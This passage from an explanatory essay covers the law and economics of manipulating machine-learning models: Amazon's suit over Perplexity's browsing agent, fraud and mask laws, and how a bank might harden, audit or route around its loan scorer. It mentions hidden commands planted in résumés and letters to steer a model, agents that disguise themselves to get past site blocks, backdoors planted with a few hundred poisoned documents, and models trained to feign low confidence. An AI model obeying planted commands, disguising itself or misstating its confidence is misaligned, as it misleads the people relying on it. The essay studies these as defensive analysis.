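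On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, overturned the order. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, such as what to click. The user's browser then contacts Amazon, which Perplexity's servers never do directly. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that this means a person. The assistant is a tool, so the user was the one accessing Amazon.

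The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. It worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for browsing with an AI tool.

The court decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not have to decide whether disguising an agent makes access unauthorised. The ruling is narrow in other ways too. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not consider other legal claims. Ropes & Gray also warn that a company whose own servers contact the website might get a different result.

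If other courts follow this approach, it may protect people who make tools for misleading models better than it protects their users. A developer of AdNauseam, for example, could argue that the user's browser clicks on the advertisements and that the developer accesses nothing. In comments on McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms it sets for its users.

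Goldman thinks website owners need the power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more power than they should have. If courts enforce every restriction, people could face serious legal trouble for not checking whether each site allowed their visit.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about what its servers do (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, which Amazon says does not identify itself while browsing. Muse's users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI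 agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge in Amazon's suit against Perplexity thought a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove that Perplexity broke the law.

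### Laws that may decide the case first

When someone misleads a model, other laws often fit better than hacking law. The table compares hacking law with the laws that seem more likely to settle each case.

| Manipulation | Position under hacking law | More likely to decide the case |
|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign | Arguable, with no ruling | Traffic and injury law |
| False income on a loan form | Weak, because the bank invites applicants to submit the form | Laws against fraud and false statements |
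| Hidden false skills in a résumé | Damage is doubtful, with no ruling | Fraud law |
| Decoy ad clicks | Damage is doubtful, with no ruling | Contract law |
| Face paint at a protest | Weak, with no ruling | Anti-mask laws, where they exist |
| Poisoned artwork | Arguable if the artist meant to damage a model, with no ruling | Copyright and contract law |
| Disguised shopping agent | The Ninth Circuit found the developer unlikely to be liable | Contract law |

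The stop sign is the easiest case. California's Vehicle Code, for example, prohibits attaching any material to an official traffic sign without authority, and sets heavier penalties if someone is hurt. A prosecutor could convict the founder under this law without explaining how a car's detector works. The law also does not apply to people who wear make-up.

False statements are almost as straightforward. In the United States it is a federal crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a bank's decision on a loan, and the prosecution does not have to show that the bank lost money. The good borrower who overstates her income because the model scored her too low can commit this crime even if she repays every instalment. Someone who pays off her credit card for a day and truthfully reports a zero balance has not made a false statement, unless the form also asks about money she plans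 to borrow and she answers falsely.

Fraud law used to assume that a lie deceives a person, which could have protected someone who lied only to software. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 also covers representations submitted to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, whether or not a human is involved. An applicant who claims skills he lacks in hidden text could therefore be making a false representation even if only a model reads it. To convict him, a court would also have to find that he was dishonest and meant to make a gain or cause a loss. It is less clear whether a hidden command to recommend him would count as a false representation, because a command is neither true nor false.

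Fraud is harder to establish for decoy clicks. In 2021 a New York jury convicted Aleksandr Zhukov of wire fraud for collecting payment for advertisement views that he had faked with rented servers. AdNauseam's users receive no money for their clicks. An advertising network or advertiser would have a better chance with a contract claim if the user had agreed to terms that forbid automated clicking.

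A company that can't win under hacking law may still win under contract law. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying publicly available data from a website was not access without authorisation under the CFAA. But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. Contract law therefore gives companies a lot of power over people who have to accept their terms to use a service, but much less over a pedestrian, who has not agreed to anything.

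Pedestrians and protesters face more legal risk from anti-mask laws, many of which are older than face recognition. Virginia prohibits adults from hiding a substantial part of the face with a mask, hood or other device in public to conceal their identity, with exceptions such as holiday costumes. Printed glasses probably hide too little of the face to count, and it is unclear whether paint is a device. Germany's broader federal law on assemblies forbids people to attend outdoor demonstrations in makeup or clothing that is suited to preventing identification and intended to prevent it. Under a rule like that, someone who paints her face to defeat police cameras could be breaking the law even if the paint doesn't work.

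Copyright law matters to an artist who poisons her pictures mainly because it determines whether the developer was entitled to copy them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US district judge held that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Even if fair use allows a developer to copy a picture from the web, that alone does not oblige the artist to publish pictures that are good for training. No court appears to have decided whether she owes the developer anything if the picture damages its model. Her position would be much weaker if she had licensed the picture for training, because the developer could then argue that she had not delivered what it paid for.

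## How should the operator of a model respond?

The law leaves operators a lot of freedom to defend their models against people who alter their own data. Engineers usually recommend hardening the model, which means training it so that manipulated inputs change its output less often. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that hardening can also leave people fewer ways to resist a system or find out what it does.

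### What hardening takes away

Their examples are all techniques that security researchers class as attacks. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A woman who suspects that a face recognition company trained on her photograph could use this test to gather evidence for a lawsuit. Photographers who cover protests could alter their pictures before posting them, so that software can't pick out the faces. When a lender keeps its model secret, extracting information through repeated queries may be one of the few ways to find out whether its decisions depend on race or gender.

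Albert and colleagues also imagine an arms race between a government and peaceful protesters. The protesters wear masks, and the government adopts face recognition that works on covered faces. They try patterned clothing, and the government installs software that resists the patterns. When they turn to printed glasses, it stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The protesters end up under closer surveillance than before.

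This scenario is hypothetical. A new recogniser can also defeat such tricks without anyone hardening it, as happened with Fawkes cloaks, so a vendor that refused to harden its product might protect people only until the next routine improvement in its accuracy.

Defenders of hardening can reply that fraud and safety systems need it regardless of who objects. A driverless car has to read a stop sign even if someone has put stickers on it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, doubt that most companies need robust models. But they make exceptions for banks, because successful attackers stand to gain so much, and for governments, which may face hostile states.

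Hardening can also protect the people in the data. If nobody can tell whether a record was in a training set, the woman loses her evidence, but a stranger also can't find out that her neighbour's file was in a collection of defaulted loans.

Albert and colleagues want vendors to assess a system's effects on human rights before selling it, and to refuse to harden systems for clients such as an authoritarian government that uses face recognition against protesters. They concede that voluntary measures have struggled to restrain the spyware industry. A bank can resolve the conflict more easily than a camera seller can, because it can block the queries a thief would use to copy its model and still give an independent auditor the access that a suspicious applicant would otherwise have to take.

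### When does a robust model pay for itself?

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because they ignore fragile patterns that do help prediction. Raff and colleagues weigh this loss against the attacks that a robust model prevents. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If every error costs 1, the average cost per input is

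ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + A × p

robust model: 1 − A + z

The two models are equally accurate overall when z = A × p, where z is the accuracy lost by using the robust model, A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using.

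Errors rarely cost the same. When a bank lends to an ordinary bad risk by mistake, it may recover some of the money through the courts, but a fraudster may have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

z = r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p)

With r at 10, a robust model could be only 86.3 per cent accurate and still break even. But robust models are more expensive to train. Raff and colleagues report that training one can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and a bank that retrains every quarter needs this extra computation each time.

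Their calculation treats every manipulated input as an attack. Suppose instead that half of them are obfuscations that cost the operator nothing under either model, like the make-up of a customer whom the shop has never banned. These drop out of both sides, which leaves

0.99 × (1 − A) + 0.005 = 0.995 × (1 − A + z)

Now z is only about 0.48 points, and the robust model has to reach about 94.5 per cent.

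The choice of model can depend on how many of the manipulated inputs are attacks. If all of them are, a robust model that is exactly 94.5 per cent accurate prevents 450 errors in every 100,000 decisions. If half are harmless, it causes about 20 additional harmful errors compared with the ordinary model.

The other half might also be good borrowers whom the ordinary model wrongly refused, and who changed their forms to get the right decision. If the robust model refuses them all again, and a wrongful refusal is as bad as any other error, it would need 95.03 per cent accuracy to break even, slightly more than the ordinary model has. An operator that counts everyone who alters an input as an attacker may therefore accept lower accuracy for a model that repeats its earlier mistakes.

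The operator also has to estimate p. The property data firm Cotality (2026) estimated that 1 in 119 US mortgage applications showed indications of fraud risk in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1 in 129 in the first (reported in HousingWire, 2026). For loans on multi-family buildings the estimate was 1 in 27, which would lower the break-even accuracy to 91.5 per cent. These figures cover applications with warning signs, not proven frauds.

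Raff and colleagues recommend that operators thoroughly check a random sample of their own decisions. If a bank finds 10 manipulated forms in a random sample of 1,000, the true share is probably between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. If reviewers also record the kind of manipulation in each form, the bank can estimate how much of it is harmful.

To catch mortgage fraud, somebody has to check the income that applicants report, because no method of training can reveal whether an applicant invented the figure. Robustness is not the right defence, even with an accurate p. A robust model gives the same output when its input changes slightly, but a loan model's output should respond to a change in income.

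### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which examines images of web pages for fake login screens. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the tricks were crude. Phishers had blurred the logo on 23 pages, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. The researchers couldn't prove that no phisher had used gradients, but phishers could have made all of these pages without them.

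They also studied a competition to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them. The winning team of two used the fewest queries, 320, but took all 42 days. The third-place contestant used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, but in this case the count left out most of the work.

Facebook's defence against spam, another of their cases, has several layers, so it doesn't depend on any single model. It looks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for suspicious activity such as posting unusually fast. Only after that does a classifier judge the content. A spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped him. A bank could similarly limit how often anyone can query its online calculator, without much inconvenience to honest applicants. The limit would also stop an amateur testing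 the model for discrimination, which is another reason to give auditors their own access.

Apruzzese and colleagues say that crafting and using an adversarial example is malicious, though the example itself isn't. This is reasonable for phishing, where nearly everybody who tries to get past the detector means harm, but it poorly describes a protester in face paint. Their evidence also can't show what share of the people who alter their faces or forms are attackers.

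### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An operator can't see motives, so it needs some responses that don't depend on them. One is to withhold predictions when the model is unsure and let a person decide. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

Here q is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when q is 50 per cent. Suppose the bank sends every application with an entropy of at least 0.95 to a loan officer. This covers scores from about 37 to 63, so the applicant who moves from 58 to 62 gains nothing, because the officer will read her form either way. She would have to cut her monthly repayments by £225 to reach 64 and avoid review, three times the cut she needed to reach 60.

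Papernot expects attackers to adapt to any such threshold, and points out that they can often raise a neural network's confidence as well as change its answer. He thinks it is more reliable to check whether the training data contain similar cases with the same outcome.

Much of the burden of filtering falls on honest people. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applications are manipulated, and that a filter holds up 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It then holds up 90 manipulated applications and 495 honest ones.

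Those 495 are unlikely to be a random selection. Sargeant and colleagues explain that models' predictions tend to be less certain for groups with few or patchy records in lending data. Applicants from these groups wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. This could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the bank applies the same threshold to everyone. Sargeant and colleagues would prefer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones. They consider this legally safer, but they don't know whether it would improve decisions, because people often accept a model's recommendation even when it is wrong.

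A dishonest bank could also use uncertainty as an excuse. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep giving correct answers for a chosen group of people, but with artificially low confidence. A bank could then put that group through a long, demanding review without formally refusing anyone.

Rabanser and colleagues propose comparing a model's confidence with its results. If a model assigns 55 per cent confidence to a set of predictions and 95 per cent of them are correct, either somebody deliberately lowered its confidence or the operator calibrated it badly. An auditor supplies the test cases, and the operator uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran them through its real model. The audit can miss the problem if the test cases include too few people from the targeted group. Rabanser and colleagues also cite research showing that outsiders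 can deliberately trigger abstentions, which increases the amount the operator spends on human review.

### Checking the facts outside the model

For many kinds of fraud, improving the checks around a model costs less than improving the model itself. Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. Criminals got past it with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and issuing them a cryptographic key, rather than making the recogniser more robust.

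A bank can confirm an applicant's income with her employer. It can also score her on the average share of her income that she spent on debt over 90 days, instead of the current share. If she spends 40% on debt for 89 days and 35% for one, the average is 39.94%, and her score rises only from 58 to 58.04. The bank doesn't have to decide whether she was gaming its rule, or raise the pass mark and make good borrowers spend money to reach it.

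Checks like these have drawbacks. Applicants have to hand over three months of records, which reduces their privacy, and people who are paid in cash may have no records to give. Someone who paid off a debt for good last week has to wait for the average to reflect it.

### Limiting any one source in training

Papernot describes two ways to make poisoning harder without identifying who did it. One is to update a copy of the model with each new batch of training data, measure its performance on separate, trusted cases, and discard the batch if performance changes too much. An attacker then has to work slowly. But a recession can also change borrowers' behaviour quickly, and a bank using this test would then discard the data it most needed.

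The other method is to train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Each record then influences only one vote. With 100 models, the ten loans in Kulynych and colleagues' credit experiment could change at most ten votes. But that experiment had only 800 training records, so each model would have trained on only eight. Even with much more data, voting can suppress real patterns in small groups, including the wrongly refused applicants whom the ten loans were meant to help.

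Raff and colleagues worry less about poisoning, which they call unrealistic for the average company, partly because face cloaks often fail. But 250 documents in much larger datasets were enough to plant a backdoor, which is a good reason not to extend their judgement to language models trained on the open web.

### Offering another way

People have less reason to trick a model if they can ask for a human instead. Article 18 of the EU's Directive 2023/2225, on consumer credit, gives borrowers the right to human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), member states must apply the Directive's measures from 20 November 2026. An applicant with this right doesn't need to use hidden white text to request a human reader. But the lender has to pay for the reviewers, and a rushed reviewer may just repeat the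 model's answer.

An opt-out can also leave people with less privacy. Albert and colleagues report that Clearview AI required people to send it an image of their government identification to opt out. A shop could instead offer an entrance without cameras, but would need to staff it because banned shoplifters would use it too.

### A threat-model entry for the loan scorer

Apruzzese and colleagues describe attackers by their goals, knowledge, capabilities and strategies, and want every threat model to include the costs to both attacker and defender. A bank that writes its own threat model should also include what applicants can lose, or it will count only its own losses. For the toy loan model, the entry could begin like this:

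- The purpose is to lend to people who have at least a 60 per cent chance of repaying, judged by their finances.
- The bank is harmed if it lends because of a false fact or a command that its staff didn't see.
- Applicants are harmed if the bank refuses people who would repay, judges them on something other than their finances, or keeps them waiting too long.
- Applicants control their own forms, letters and spending, and can see the calculator and the final decision. A fraud ring can also forge documents and apply many times. Neither can change the model's files.

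The bank then sorts manipulations by what people do rather than why. It blocks false facts and hidden commands. It tolerates real changes, even those an applicant makes only to raise a score. If such changes cause losses, the bank improves its measurements. When a manipulation suggests that the model uses a feature it shouldn't or wrongly refuses some people, the bank treats the manipulation as a complaint about the system.

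| Manipulation | Category | What the bank does | Main cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraud ring forges payslips | Block | Confirms pay with employers | Honest applicants wait longer |
| An applicant overstates her income | Block | Corrects the figure and scores her again | People with irregular pay struggle to prove it |
| A letter contains a hidden command to approve | Block | Removes the command and shows it to the loan officer | The officer may blame someone who used a template unknowingly |
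| An applicant clears her card for a day | Tolerate | Averages debts over 90 days | Recent improvements count for less |
| Someone queries the calculator repeatedly | Tolerate up to a limit | Slows heavy use and gives auditors separate access | Some curious applicants have to wait |
| Applicants wait until morning to apply | Complaint | Reviews whether to use the hour at all | The model may lose some accuracy |
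| A group repays extra loans to change the model | Complaint | Checks how often it wrongly refuses the people they want to help | Correcting the model may let in more defaulters |
| A letter contains a hidden request for a human reader | Complaint | Adds that option to the form | Staff review more applications |

Some cases belong in two categories. For example, a good borrower whom the model underrates might overstate her income. The bank should block the false figure, but if her true figures show that she would repay, it should also investigate why the model refused her.

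The Directive draws a similar line between false facts and true ones. If a lender assessed a borrower's creditworthiness incorrectly, it can't later cancel her loan or change it to her disadvantage for that reason, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. The applicant who truthfully reported a cleared card would probably keep her loan, while the one who invented an income could lose hers. According to the European Parliament's summary, lenders should also use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's financial and economic circumstances. The hour at which someone applies probably wouldn't qualify.

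The bank can also use the categories to decide what to include in p when it considers buying a robust model. It should count only manipulations it has reason to block, and leave out forged payslips and invented incomes even though it has reason to block them, because a robust model would also treat them as true.
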